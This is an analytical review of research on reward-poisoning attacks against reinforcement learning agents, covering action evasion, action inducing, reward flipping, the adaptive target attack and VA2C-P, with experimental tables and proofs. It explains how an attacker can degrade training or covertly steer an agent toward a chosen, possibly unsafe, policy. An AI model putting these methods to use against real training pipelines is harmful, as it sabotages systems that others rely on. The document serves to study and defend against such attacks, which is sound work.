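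The bound also affects the theory because it means the agent no longer trains in a strictly fixed environment. The attacker can impose $E/B$ full penalties in one episode, which is 100 in Hopper, where an episode can last 1,000 steps. After that, the agent receives the true reward for any action, so the same action in the same state may be penalized early in an episode but not later.

### Hopper in full

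Hopper is the only task for which Xu and colleagues report exact scores for all three attacks and the spread between runs. Without an attack, the best policy scores 3,502 on average with TD3 and 3,496 with SAC. The table gives the average score under attack, with the spread in brackets.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, random corruption | 3,580 (147) | 3,524 (212) | 3,482 (215) | 3,021 (1,032) |
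| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 (133) | 2,845 (895) | 159 (286) | 23 (49) |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 (87) | 3,072 (860) | 963 (206) | 1,501 (690) |
| SAC, random corruption | 3,468 (106) | 3,414 (114) | 3,355 (296) | 3,492 (90) |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 (125) | 3,335 (165) | 2,220 (1,134) | 55 (113) |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 (107) | 3,489 (81) | 2,224 (1,118) | 2,901 (628) |

The researchers label the bracketed figures as variances, but they look like standard deviations. A variance of 106 would mean that ten runs averaging around 3,468 typically differed from that average by only 10 points, which is implausibly close for deep reinforcement learning.

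When an attack changes the rewards at 1 per cent of steps, its effect depends heavily on which rewards it changes. Random corruption leaves TD3 performing about as well as it would without an attack, while action evasion lowers the score of its best policy to 159. SAC is more resistant at 1 per cent, scoring 2,220, but at 2 per cent it does hardly better than TD3.

The damage increases abruptly with the number of altered rewards. When action evasion alters 3,000 rewards (0.5 per cent), TD3 still averages 2,845, but with 6,000 it averages almost nothing. A plausible reason is that the smaller budgets run out while the agent is still exploring. At 0.1 per cent the attacker can alter 600 rewards, which six fully penalised episodes would use up. The agent would then have nearly all of its training left to recover.

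Some of the averages combine very different runs. For TD3 under action evasion at 1 per cent, nine runs near 64 and one near 1,014 would produce the reported mean and spread. One run that learned nothing and nine that scored about 3,360 would be enough to explain the drop to 3,021 under random corruption at 2 per cent. This one result is weak evidence that random corruption starts to work at higher budgets, especially as SAC shows no such drop.

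Action inducing appears to be less effective with a larger budget. Doubling the budget from 1 to 2 per cent raises the agent's score from 963 to 1,501 with TD3 and from 2,224 to 2,901 with SAC. The attack follows the same rule at both budgets, so the two versions should behave alike until the 6,000th altered reward, when the one with the smaller budget stops. It is hard to see why continuing the attack would help the agent. Chance could explain the rise with SAC, which is about 1.7 standard errors, and less plausibly the rise with TD3, which is about 2.4. If each run drew a new random policy, some draws would also have been more harmful than others.

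The lowest scores are below the floor derived above. With $V^*$ at 3,500 and $E$ at 2,500, an efficient learner should have kept a policy that scores about 1,000, yet action evasion leaves scores of 159, 55 and 23. So the theory can't fully explain the attack's success in Hopper. One possibility is that the agents failed to find the best policy of the poisoned environment. Another is discounting, which the theory leaves out. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting, 100 penalties of 25 at the start of an episode subtract about 1,585 from the discounted return, while 1,000 steps at 3.5 each add only about 350. An agent that maximizes discounted return would fall over early rather than hop through the penalties, even though hopping brings in more reward over the full episode.

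### Where the attacks fail

On the other tasks, random corruption usually left scores close to those without an attack, while the two penalty attacks usually lowered them. Neither penalty attack was consistently better. Xu and colleagues found action evasion much more effective against DDPG in HalfCheetah, and action inducing more effective against a dueling DQN in MountainCar. In Hopper, contrary to expectation, action inducing did not do more damage than action evasion, perhaps because it penalises more of the agent's exploration and so reaches the hard limits sooner.

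The clearest failure is against a dueling DQN on LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that the efficient-learner assumption may not hold there, but the penalty may also have been too small. Of the eight tasks, LunarLander has the lowest ratio of $B$ to the reward range, and part of its reward comes at the end, with 100 for a safe landing and −100 for a crash. With penalties of 4, an agent could take almost 50 penalised actions to land safely and still earn more than one that avoided every penalty and crashed. This resembles the earlier delayed-bonus example, in which a penalty above the threshold still failed.

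The 2022 version lists slightly different failures. In that version, Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent scored lower than it did both without an attack and under random corruption, which is a low bar. Action evasion with a random policy failed in LunarLander against the double dueling network. Action inducing failed against PPO in Swimmer and against the double dueling network in Acrobot.

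That version also included a third attack, which gives the agent a bonus for copying the random policy. Action inducing, which penalises every departure from that policy, usually did more damage, but in Acrobot and MountainCar it worked better against the dueling network and worse against the double dueling network. The researchers suspect that the double dueling network explores poor actions more often. If so, action inducing would have to penalise much more exploration.

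### The size of the penalty and the radius

To isolate the effect of penalty size, the researchers removed the limits on $C$ and $E$ and tested only the tasks with discrete actions. Small penalties had little effect. As the penalty grew, the agent's best policy got worse, until further increases changed almost nothing. The theory predicts this, because once the agent has settled on the best policy that avoids all penalties, their size no longer matters. The effect of random corruption depended on its sign. In Acrobot, where the agent loses 1 per step and does well by finishing early, random penalties left a dueling DQN unharmed, but random bonuses made it considerably worse as they grew.

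For continuous actions, the attacker must also choose the radius $\rho$. Xu and colleagues give its range as 0.3 to 0.75, but list values between 1 and 2.2 for the individual tasks. The listed values appear to be distances that have not been divided by the largest possible distance $L$. Hopper has three motors with settings from −1 to 1, so $L$ is about 3.46. Dividing by $L$ converts Hopper's listed radii of 2 for action evasion and 1.1 for action inducing to 0.58 and 0.32. Across all tasks, the converted values range from 0.31 to 0.78, close to the stated range.

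In a test on Hopper with TD3, a penalty of 25 and no limit on the step budget, action evasion did more harm with a larger radius, as expected, because a larger radius rules out more actions. Action inducing did more harm with a smaller radius, also as expected, because the agent then has less room to deviate from the random policy. The researchers avoided extreme radii because the efficient-learner assumption might not hold for them.

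However, some of the radii in the main experiments may already be extreme. No Hopper action is more than 1.73 from the middle setting of all three motors. Wherever $\pi^\dagger$ puts the motors near the middle, as untrained networks often do, action evasion with a radius of 2 penalises every action the agent could take. The agent can then reduce its penalties only by ending the episode sooner, which in Hopper means falling over. Best scores as low as 55 and 23 would fit this explanation. The attack would also use up its step budget quickly, so the early damage would have to last through a long stretch of true rewards. Xu and colleagues do not report which actions their agents ended up taking, which would show whether this happened.

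The attacker also has to find a good radius. Xu and colleagues say in the 2022 version that they chose values that significantly reduced the agent's performance. A real black-box attacker gets no trial runs against the victim, so the MuJoCo results show what the attacks can do with a well-chosen radius. The Hopper test suggests that the radius need not be exact, but it covers only one simulated robot and one learner.

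### What a good policy is worth to the attacker

Action evasion with a random policy wastes penalties on actions that a good agent would never take. An attacker who already has a good policy can penalise the actions such an agent would take. To measure how much this helps, Xu and colleagues let the attacker train in the environment beforehand, for as many steps as the agent but with a different algorithm. They compared attacks using a random policy, the best policy from this training, and a medium policy that scored about halfway between those two. In HalfCheetah, for example, the best policies scored about 12,400 to 12,800 and the medium ones about 6,000.

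Both trained policies usually made action evasion much stronger, and both worked in every case the researchers discuss in the 2022 version. With the best policy, the attack reduced the score of a dueling DQN in MountainCar to −200 by corrupting 4 per cent of steps, and that of the double dueling network in Acrobot to −500 by corrupting 2 per cent. These are the lowest scores the two tasks allow, so neither agent learned to finish its task. MountainCar and Acrobot are also the two tasks in which $E$ exceeds the range of episode totals, and a smaller $E$ might have prevented complete failure.

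Xu and colleagues' explanation is that good policies tend to resemble one another. If every successful MountainCar policy rocks the car back and forth at about the same points, penalising one policy's actions obstructs all of them. The effect is reversed for action inducing, because an agent that copies a good policy performs well. Their tests confirmed that a random policy does more harm in this attack.

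An attacker with a trained policy is no longer a black-box attacker, because it has trained in the victim's environment. It still doesn't need to know the victim's learning algorithm, and someone who runs the simulator could easily train such a policy. Even with a random policy, action evasion did more damage in a Swimmer test than VA2C-P, an earlier attack that has to know the algorithm.

### Whether agents stop taking penalised actions

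Xu and colleagues tested in MountainCar whether agents learn to avoid the penalised actions. They removed the limits and counted the corrupted steps in each stretch of training. With a penalty of 10, the count fell over time and approached zero under both attacks, and for all three kinds of policy in action evasion. The revised version reports the same pattern for different learning algorithms, with penalised actions becoming rare after the first few stretches.

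MountainCar is a favourable task for this check. Until the car first reaches the top, the agent receives −1 at every step whatever it does, so only the attacker's penalties make one action look better than another. In HalfCheetah, the penalties compete with a true reward that rises as the agent runs better. The penalty of 10 was also four times the limit in the main experiments. Finally, the theoretical bound on corrupted steps fails mainly for continuous actions, and MountainCar has only three discrete ones. A count for one of the MuJoCo tasks would have been more informative.

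### Flipping every reward

An attacker who reverses the sign of every reward must alter every step, so Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the attack has to stop after altering 1 per cent of steps. They did not limit the size of the changes. The table shows the agent's best score.

| Task and learner | Reward flipping | Random corruption | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,157 | 3,482 | 3,502 |
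| Hopper, SAC | 3,521 | 3,355 | 3,496 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 7,463 | 6,622 | 9,341 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 7,603 | 7,694 | 9,610 |

Reward flipping did about as much harm as random corruption, which in Hopper was almost none. The attacker used up its budget in roughly the first 6,000 steps, when the agent had learned very little, and the agent then trained on true rewards for the remaining 594,000. Action evasion with the same number of altered rewards reduced TD3's performance in Hopper to 159.

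According to the theory, random corruption should be harmless in HalfCheetah because episodes always last 1,000 steps, yet the agents lost 20 to 29 per cent of their score. Chance cannot be ruled out without figures for the spread of the scores. Applying a penalty of 42 to a random one in a hundred steps may also have made the Q-values harder to estimate, an effect the proof does not account for.

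Reward flipping comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who used it to test a defence in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021). Their version is much stronger. The attacker corrupts 1 per cent of episodes and multiplies the flipped rewards by a constant between 1 and 64, tuned to do the most damage to each learner. The undefended learner was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. A constant of 64 did the most damage in all six MuJoCo tasks, and TRPO failed completely. With a constant of 100, TRPO learned to make HalfCheetah run backwards.

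Xu and colleagues argue that reward flipping is a weak attack and that testing defences against weak attacks gives a false sense of security. Their experiment supports this only for the plain sign flip. Zhang and colleagues, who multiply the flipped reward by a constant, also found small constants ineffective. On Humanoid, the hardest of their tasks, TRPO learned about as well with constants of 1, 2 and 4 as with no attack. The strong version of their attack relies on very large changes to single rewards. With a constant of 64, a HalfCheetah reward of 12 becomes −768. This change of 780 is more than eighteen times what Xu and colleagues allow in their own attacks.

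## Making an agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen

Action inducing steers an agent towards a random policy, simply because random policies tend to be bad. Another attacker may have a particular policy in mind, such as one that makes a robot walk well but carry out some unsafe movement. Xu and Singh handle this case with what they call the adaptive target attack. The attacker stores the target policy $\pi^\dagger$, looks up the action it would take in the current state, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between that action and the agent's:

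$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) - \Delta \cdot d\big(a, \pi^\dagger(s)\big).$$

The attacker has to choose only one number, the penalty size $\Delta > 0$. The target policy must be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, because some learners can learn only deterministic policies.

With a short list of actions, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the attacker subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward whenever the agent takes any action but the target one. This is action inducing with a chosen policy in place of a random one. In the ten-step example, R gives 1 and L gives 0.2. Suppose the attacker wants R on the first five steps and L on the last five. With $\Delta = 2$, the agent receives 1 for R and −1.8 for L in the first half, and −1 for R and 0.2 for L in the second half. Its best policy is now the target policy, which has a true return of 6.

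With continuous actions, the penalty grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target action. If $\Delta$ is 50 in HalfCheetah, an agent that sets each of the six motors 0.1 away from its target setting is at a distance of 0.05 and loses 2.5 in reward. An agent that matches five motors but sets the sixth to the opposite extreme loses about 20.

Despite its name, the adaptive target attack is non-adaptive under the definition in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2020). That paper calls an attack adaptive if its changes depend on the agent's learning progress, and non-adaptive if they depend only on the state, the action and the next state. The adaptive target attack must be non-adaptive because the theory behind it requires the poisoned environment to stay fixed.

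### Three conditions on the poisoned environment

Xu and Singh score the attack by the average distance between the agent's actions and the target actions over all $T$ steps of training:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(a^t, \pi^\dagger(s^t)\big)\right].$$

(They write it as $\epsilon$, which in the untargeted paper denotes the learner's shortfall in value.) They measure behaviour during training because learning algorithms do not specify which of the policies they produce along the way is the final one, so users choose one by their own criteria.

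The preprint then sets out three conditions under which an attack with a fixed false reward function will succeed cheaply.

- **Learnability.** The agent can learn the poisoned environment: with probability at least $1-p$, its actions are on average no more than $\delta$ away from the optimal ones.
- **Optimality.** The target policy is the optimal policy of the poisoned environment.
- **Proportionality.** The change to any reward is at most $\Delta$ times the distance from the target action, $\lvert\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(s,a) - \mathcal{R}(s,a)\rvert \le \Delta \cdot d(a,\pi^\dagger(s))$. Target actions therefore keep their true rewards.

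If all three hold, Xu and Singh prove that

$$\bar d \le \delta + p, \qquad B = \Delta, \qquad C \le (\delta + p)\,T\,\Delta,$$

where $C$ is now the total budget, the sum of the sizes of all changes.

In the proof, optimality means that the optimal actions are the target actions, so by learnability the agent's average distance from the target is at most $\delta$ unless the training run fails. Failure has probability at most $p$, and the distance can't exceed 1, so this adds at most $p$ to the average. By proportionality, each reward change is at most $\Delta$ times the distance at that step, and summing over $T$ steps gives the bound on $C$.

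For a HalfCheetah run of 600,000 steps with a penalty of 50 and $\delta + p = 0.05$, the total change is at most 600,000 × 50 × 0.05, or 1.5 million. That is an average of 2.5 per step, in a task where the best policies earn about 12 per step. The attack may never reach the per-step bound of 50. For example, if the target action has every motor in the middle position, no action is more than 0.5 away from it, so no reward changes by more than 25.

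The adaptive target attack changes each reward by exactly $\Delta$ times the distance, so the total change is $C = \Delta\, T\, \bar d$. This total is large when the attack fails, because the distance stays large.

The attack satisfies proportionality by construction, but optimality depends on the penalty. If $D^\pi$ is the total distance from the target that a policy $\pi$ accumulates in an average episode, its value in the poisoned environment is $V^\pi - \Delta D^\pi$. The target beats every policy that departs from it if

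$$\Delta > \frac{V^\pi - V^{\pi^\dagger}}{D^\pi} \quad\text{for all such } \pi.$$

This is the same calculation as for the untargeted attacks, with accumulated distance in place of the number of penalised steps. A black-box attacker doesn't know the values the calculation requires, so it must guess a penalty and hope it is large enough.

The preprint assumes learnability, but this requires only that some $\delta$ and $p$ exist for each environment the attack creates. That is always true, because no distance exceeds 1 and so $\delta = 1$ satisfies the assumption. The assumption is informative only if $\delta$ is small, and an attacker can't determine from the theorem whether it will be.

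### Few altered rewards and a small total change

On a task with continuous actions, the adaptive target attack changes nearly every reward, because a neural network almost never outputs exactly the target setting for every motor, and exploration noise would alter the output if it did. Most of the changes are small once the agent has learned. Xu and colleagues describe their untargeted attacks, by contrast, as corrupting rewards at only a small fraction of the training steps.

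The targeted attack in the HalfCheetah calculation would spread its total budget of 1.5 million over all 600,000 steps. With penalties of 42, the size used in the untargeted HalfCheetah tests, an attack would reach the same total after changing about 35,700 rewards, or only 6 per cent of steps. The targeted attack would therefore need a step budget almost seventeen times larger.

The targeted attack's small changes are less conspicuous, but a spot check is more likely to find one because the attack alters almost every reward. Someone able to recompute the true reward at a randomly chosen step would almost certainly find a discrepancy on the first try. If the attacker had altered only 6 per cent of the rewards, finding one would take about 17 tries on average.

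The two measures agree again when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Every altered reward then changes by exactly $\Delta$, so the share of altered steps equals the average distance $\bar d$.

### Why this penalty gives the widest margin

Many false reward functions satisfy the three conditions. Xu and Singh choose the proportional penalty because, within this class, it gives the target policy the largest margin over its rivals. The margin over a rival $\pi$ is the difference between the two policies' values in the poisoned environment, $\widehat V^{\pi^\dagger} - \widehat V^\pi$.

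The proof starts from proportionality, which prevents an attack from subtracting more than $\Delta \cdot d(a,\pi^\dagger(s))$ from any reward. Since the attacker leaves the transitions alone, a policy visits the same states as it would without the attack. Adding up the rewards along an episode gives

$$\widehat V^{\pi} \ge V^{\pi} - \Delta D^\pi.$$

The target policy is at distance zero from itself, so its rewards stay as they were and $\widehat V^{\pi^\dagger} = V^{\pi^\dagger}$. Subtracting one from the other gives

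$$\widehat V^{\pi^\dagger} - \widehat V^{\pi} \;\le\; V^{\pi^\dagger} - V^{\pi} + \Delta D^\pi.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every attack in the class. The adaptive target attack always subtracts the full amount that proportionality allows, so it reaches this limit for all rivals at once. Its margin over the closest rival is therefore at least as wide as any other attack in the class can make it. (The preprint prints the inequality for $\widehat V^\pi$ the wrong way round, but its inequality for the margin is correct.)

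The theorem is stated in terms of the closest rival policy, so it is of little use when states or actions are continuous. As with the untargeted attacks, a rival that differs from the target only in an extremely rare state has almost the same value whatever the penalty, so the smallest margin is zero. The proof gives the widest margin against each rival separately, which is more useful.

It also follows that if any attack in the class makes the target optimal with some $\Delta$, the adaptive target attack does so with the same $\Delta$. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Xu and Singh describe the attack as the instance of their framework that needs the smallest change per step.

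However, an attack outside the class can do better on this measure. In the two-action example with L as the target throughout, the adaptive target attack needs a penalty above 0.8, because R earns 0.8 more than L. An attacker who also adds a bonus to L's reward needs only a little over 0.4 for each, since the bonus and penalty together close the gap. Proportionality rules out the bonus because the attacker would have to add it at nearly every step.

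An attack with a narrower margin can change the rewards less in total. In the earlier example, the target policy takes R on the first five steps and L on the last five. The attacker penalises L in the first half of the episode, even though R is already the better action there. If the agent departs from the target on 5 per cent of steps, spread evenly over the episode, a penalty of 2 changes the reward by an average of 0.1 per step. An attacker who knew the rewards could leave the first half alone and subtract only 1 from R in the second, which would still make L better there by 0.2. The average change would fall to 0.025 per step, as long as the narrower margin didn't make the agent explore more.

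Rakhsha et al. (2021), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, search for the optimal attack under several measures of attack cost. Xu and Singh's attacker lacks the information for such a search. It can instead penalise every departure from the chosen policy, which has a higher attack cost than necessary but doesn't require knowing which departures would otherwise earn the agent more reward.

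### The greedy and neighbourhood attacks

To test their choice, Xu and Singh compare it with two simpler attacks of their own design.

The greedy target attack applies only when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. It adds $\Delta$ to the reward for the target action and subtracts $\Delta$ for any other. With episodes of equal length, the bonus widens the margin, but the attack has to change the reward at every step, including those where the agent already takes the target action. If an agent takes the target action at 95 per cent of steps, the greedy attack changes the rewards by twenty times as much in total as the adaptive target attack with the same $\Delta$.

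The bonus can also backfire when episodes vary in length. Suppose following the target from the start ends the episode after two steps, for a total bonus of $2\Delta$, while one wrong action at the start leads to nine further steps at which the agent can take the target action. The second route earns $-\Delta + 9\Delta = 8\Delta$, so the agent does better by deviating once, and a larger $\Delta$ widens the gap. Under the adaptive target attack, the target policy never incurs a penalty and no policy can receive a bonus, so the agent cannot offset a penalty with bonuses from a longer episode.

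The neighbourhood target attack, for continuous actions, subtracts a fixed $\Delta$ if the action is further than some radius $r$ from the target action and leaves the reward alone otherwise. This is the action-inducing rule, again with a chosen policy. An example with a single motor shows its weakness. Let the motor's setting $a$ range from −1 to 1, let the true reward equal $a$, and let the target be 0. The largest possible distance between two settings is 2, so the proportional penalty is $\Delta \lvert a\rvert / 2$. With $\Delta = 4$ and a radius of 0.2, the agent receives the following rewards.

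| Motor setting | True reward | Proportional penalty | Neighbourhood attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Under the proportional penalty, every move towards the target raises the reward, but under the neighbourhood attack an agent at 0.6 receives more by moving away from the target to 1, because the penalty is the same everywhere outside the radius and only the true reward varies. Algorithms such as DDPG and TD3 adjust the policy by following the slope of their estimated Q-values, so they could easily end up at 1. If the agent does find the unpenalised region, its best setting is at the edge, 0.2, where exploration noise keeps pushing it back into the penalised region.

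A smaller radius would bring the best setting closer to the target but make the region harder to find, and a larger one would do the opposite. Xu and Singh point out that there may be no radius that solves both problems.

A penalty that grows with the square of the distance would push the agent toward the target from far away, but it becomes too weak close by. In the single-motor example, it gives a reward of $a - a^2$, which is highest at 0.5. The proportional penalty has a sharp corner at the target, which can keep the optimum exactly there even though the true reward favors moving away.

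### Random, medium and expert targets

The main experiments in the 2023 preprint use MountainCar, with a double dueling deep Q-network trained for 240,000 steps, and HalfCheetah, with TD3 trained for 600,000. Xu and Singh repeated each experiment ten times. For each task they used a random, a medium and an expert target, which correspond to the random, medium and best policies of the untargeted tests. In MountainCar, the medium target scores −156 and the expert target −101. In HalfCheetah, they score 5,947 and 12,766. The trained targets again came from a different algorithm than the one under attack.

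Xu and Singh's target policies include some that perform at a medium or expert level. They chose these because a policy can score highly on the agent's own measure and still contain behaviour that the agent's owner doesn't want, and the high score would make the attack harder to detect. However, the medium and expert targets are ordinary trained policies with no such behaviour added.

With no limit on the total budget, a large enough penalty brought the agent close to all three kinds of target in both tasks. As the penalty shrank, the average distance from the target first grew slightly and then, in some cases, jumped to about what it would be without an attack. This fits the fact that the target is the optimal policy only when the penalty is above a threshold. Above that threshold the agent learns the target, though sometimes more slowly.

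A higher penalty did not always raise the total cost. Suppose raising the penalty from 20 to 50 cuts the average distance from 0.25 to 0.08. The cost per step then falls from 5 to 4, because the agent departs less from the target policy. If raising the penalty further to 100 only cuts the distance to 0.07, the cost rises to 7. An attacker who guesses too low may therefore incur a higher total cost, and achieve less, than one who guesses somewhat too high.

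With the same $\Delta$ and still no limit on the total, the greedy attack brought the agent about as close to the target but used a far larger total. The neighbourhood attack did worse on both measures. Xu and Singh conclude that it is inferior whatever the radius, but they tried only two values, which they describe as the radius of the action space and twice that radius. Taken literally, the larger value would cover the whole space and leave no action to penalise. By the radius of the action space, they more likely mean half the range of a single motor. In HalfCheetah that would make the two radii 1 and 2, or 0.20 and 0.41 after division by the largest possible distance. Both are large for an attack meant to teach the agent a specific policy. The single-motor example gives good reason to expect the neighbourhood attack to do worse, but tests at two radii can't show that it does so at every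 radius.

Xu and Singh also tracked the distance to the target policy during training. Under the adaptive target attack, it fell gradually in both tasks and for all targets, as the efficient-learner assumption predicts. For the medium and expert targets, it also fell without any attack, presumably because good policies have something in common. The effect of the attack is therefore the gap between the distances with and without it, and a small final distance from an expert policy is weaker evidence that the attack worked than the same distance from a random policy.

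### What happens when the budget runs out

In a second set of tests, the attacker had to stop once the total change to the rewards reached a fixed limit. Xu and Singh set the penalty at 3 for MountainCar and 50 for HalfCheetah. The largest limits for which they show the whole course of training averaged 0.3 per step for MountainCar and 7.5 for HalfCheetah.

In MountainCar this allows a total change of 72,000, or 24,000 altered rewards. The greedy attack alters the reward at every step, so it reaches the limit after a tenth of the training run. The adaptive target attack alters the reward only when the agent departs from the target, so it can last the whole run if this happens at no more than 10 per cent of steps. In HalfCheetah the limit is 4.5 million, which lasts for 300,000 steps if the agent's average distance from the target is 0.3 and for all 600,000 if it is 0.15. Over the full run,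 this limit allows an average change of 7.5 per step, more than half of the 12 per step that the best policies earn.

Under the adaptive target attack, the distance dropped quickly and stayed low for a long time. In some cases it rose slowly again late in training, but it stayed below its level without an attack. Under the greedy and neighbourhood attacks, the distance also dropped at first, but it rose again much sooner and faster, sometimes to above its level without an attack. When the limit was not too small, the adaptive target attack always kept the average distance over the whole run low.

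Xu and Singh explain the difference by what the agent observes after the attacker stops. After the adaptive target attack, the agent seldom tries the actions that used to bring penalties, whereas after a greedy attack, the target actions lose their bonus and the agent observes this at once. This can't be the whole explanation. In the two-action example with a bonus and penalty of 2, the reward for L falls from 2.2 to 0.2 when the greedy attack ends, but the agent still estimates the reward for R at −1, so it has no reason to switch. The timing probably matters at least as much, because the greedy attacker in MountainCar has used up its budget after 24,000 steps, when the agent may still be exploring heavily.

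Another reason to expect false rewards to have a lasting effect is that deep Q-networks and TD3 store past steps in a replay buffer and keep training on them. TD3's buffer usually holds a million steps, more than the whole HalfCheetah run. At that size, every false reward would stay in the buffer until training ended.

The late rise in distance suggests that some agents had begun to recover when training stopped. The tests show that the effect can outlast the attack within a run of this length, but not how long it would last if an agent kept learning from true rewards.

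### Strong and weak results on four more tasks

Xu and Singh give exact figures for four more tasks, with no limit on the total budget. The last column of the table is the average change per step divided by the average reward range per step from the untargeted experiments (0.8 for Acrobot, 1 for CartPole, 4 for Hopper and 5 for Walker2d).

| Task, learner and penalty | Target | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step | Change ÷ reward range |
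|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN, 5 | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| | Medium | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN, 5 | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | Medium | 0.41 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG, 20 | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| | Medium | 0.54 | 0.17 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
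| | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| Walker2d, SAC, 30 | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| | Medium | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 | 1.98 |
| | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 | 1.80 |

The attack reduced the distance in all twelve cases, but by very different amounts. The best result is for Acrobot with a random target. Without an attack, the agent and the target disagree at about two thirds of steps, as expected of two unrelated policies choosing among three actions. Under attack, they disagree at only 2 per cent of steps. This is also the only case in which the step budget and the total budget are both clearly small.

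The penalty of 5 may not have made this target optimal as the theory defines it. Suppose the target, a random policy, never swings the arm up and so scores −500. A policy that finishes in 100 steps and departs from the target at two thirds of them would score higher, at about −435 including penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target would score higher, at about −99 compared with −275 for the other policy. As in the untargeted Hopper results, discounting could explain why the attack did more than the undiscounted theory guarantees.

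At the other end, SAC in Walker2d got no closer to the medium target than an average distance of 0.33, compared with 0.50 without an attack. Two actions drawn uniformly at random in Walker2d are about 0.4 apart, so an agent at 0.33 hardly follows the target policy. The 0.33 is an average over the whole run, so the agent may have ended up closer. Even this poor match took an average reward change of 9.9 per step, about twice the average reward range.

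An expert policy in Walker2d is already close to optimal under the true rewards, so even a small penalty should make it optimal in the poisoned environment. The attacker used a penalty of 30, but the agent's average distance from the expert target was still 0.30. SAC deliberately keeps its actions somewhat random, but with the same penalty it came within 0.10 of the random target, so this randomness probably accounts for no more than a third of the distance. The rest looks like a failure of learnability, in which the agent did not find the target, or found it late, even though it was the best policy available.

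In all four tasks, the agent matched the random target more closely than either of the trained ones. Random targets may be easier to copy, because an untrained network tends to give similar outputs over large regions of the state space. A skilled policy has to switch between actions at the right moments, and an agent that switches slightly too early or too late repeatedly picks a different action. If so, the medium and expert rows are a better guide for an attacker who wants a specific, skilled behaviour. In those rows, the average change to the reward per step was at least half the average reward range, and in five of the eight it exceeded the range.

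For such an attacker, the average distance may also be the wrong measure. A target policy might copy an expert except for one dangerous manoeuvre, which it performs at 1 per cent of steps. An agent that matched the expert perfectly would never perform the manoeuvre, but its average distance from this target would be at most 0.01, smaller than that of any agent in the table.

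## Attacks that use knowledge of the learner

Action evasion and the adaptive target attack each follow a fixed rule throughout training. An attacker who can look inside the learner, or simulate it, could instead save the budget for moments when the agent is easy to mislead. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) uses this idea in an attack called VA2C-P (Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison), which has untargeted and targeted versions.

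### A budget per training batch

VA2C-P targets on-policy learners such as PPO, which collect a batch of experience, update the policy from it and then discard it. The attacker intercepts the whole batch before the update, so it can use what happened at the last step to choose a false reward for the first. Xu and colleagues point out that this is not possible against an agent that learns from each reward as it arrives.

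The attacker works under two limits. If training consists of $K$ updates, the attacker may corrupt the batches for at most $C$ of them. (This is a third meaning of $C$, besides the number of altered rewards and the total change.) Within one batch of $n$ steps, the true rewards $r$ and false rewards $\check r$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\lVert \check r - r \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$, the attack power, has nothing to do with the learner's shortfall in value. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square change per step. In a batch of 1,000 steps with $\epsilon = 1$, the attacker could change every reward by 1, ten rewards by 10, or a single reward by about 32. Nothing else limits the size of a single change, so an attack can respect this budget and still produce a reward that anyone would notice.

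### How VA2C-P chooses the false rewards

For each batch, the untargeted attack goes through the following steps.

1. The attacker fits a value network of its own to the true rewards. This is the "adversarial critic" in the attack's name.
2. It simulates the update that the agent is about to make and estimates how much true reward the new policy would earn. To do this without running the policy, it gives more weight to the steps in the batch that the new policy would be more likely to repeat.
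3. It changes one reward slightly, simulates the update again and records whether the estimate rises or falls. It does this for every reward in the batch.
4. It moves all the rewards in the direction that lowers the estimate, stays within the power limit, and repeats from step 3 until the estimate stops falling.

The targeted version replaces the estimated reward with the distance between the new policy and the target policy. For a simple learner, a formula can replace the trial changes in step 3, but Sun and colleagues resort to trial changes for PPO. If a batch is one episode of 1,000 steps, the attacker needs 1,000 simulated updates before it can adjust the rewards once.

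The procedure accounts for only the next update. A false reward that does the most harm to the next policy might also lead the agent to a part of the environment where it later earns more. Planning over all the remaining updates would avoid this, but the attacker would need batches that the agent hasn't collected yet.

### The stability radius and the choice of batches

The attacker also has to decide which batches to corrupt. Sun and colleagues base this decision on how vulnerable each update is to changes in the rewards. For an algorithm $f$, a current policy $\pi$ and a batch $\mathcal{O}$, they define the $\delta$-stability radius $\phi_\delta(f,\pi,\mathcal{O})$ as the smallest attack power that can make the updated policy differ by more than $\delta$ from the one a clean update would give, so a small radius means the update is vulnerable. They measure the difference between the two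 policies in the state where it is largest.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, R and L, and a clean update would make it take R 55 per cent of the time in some state. If an attack of power 1 can lower this to 45 per cent, the policies differ by 0.1 in that state, so the stability radius for any $\delta$ below 0.1 is at most 1.

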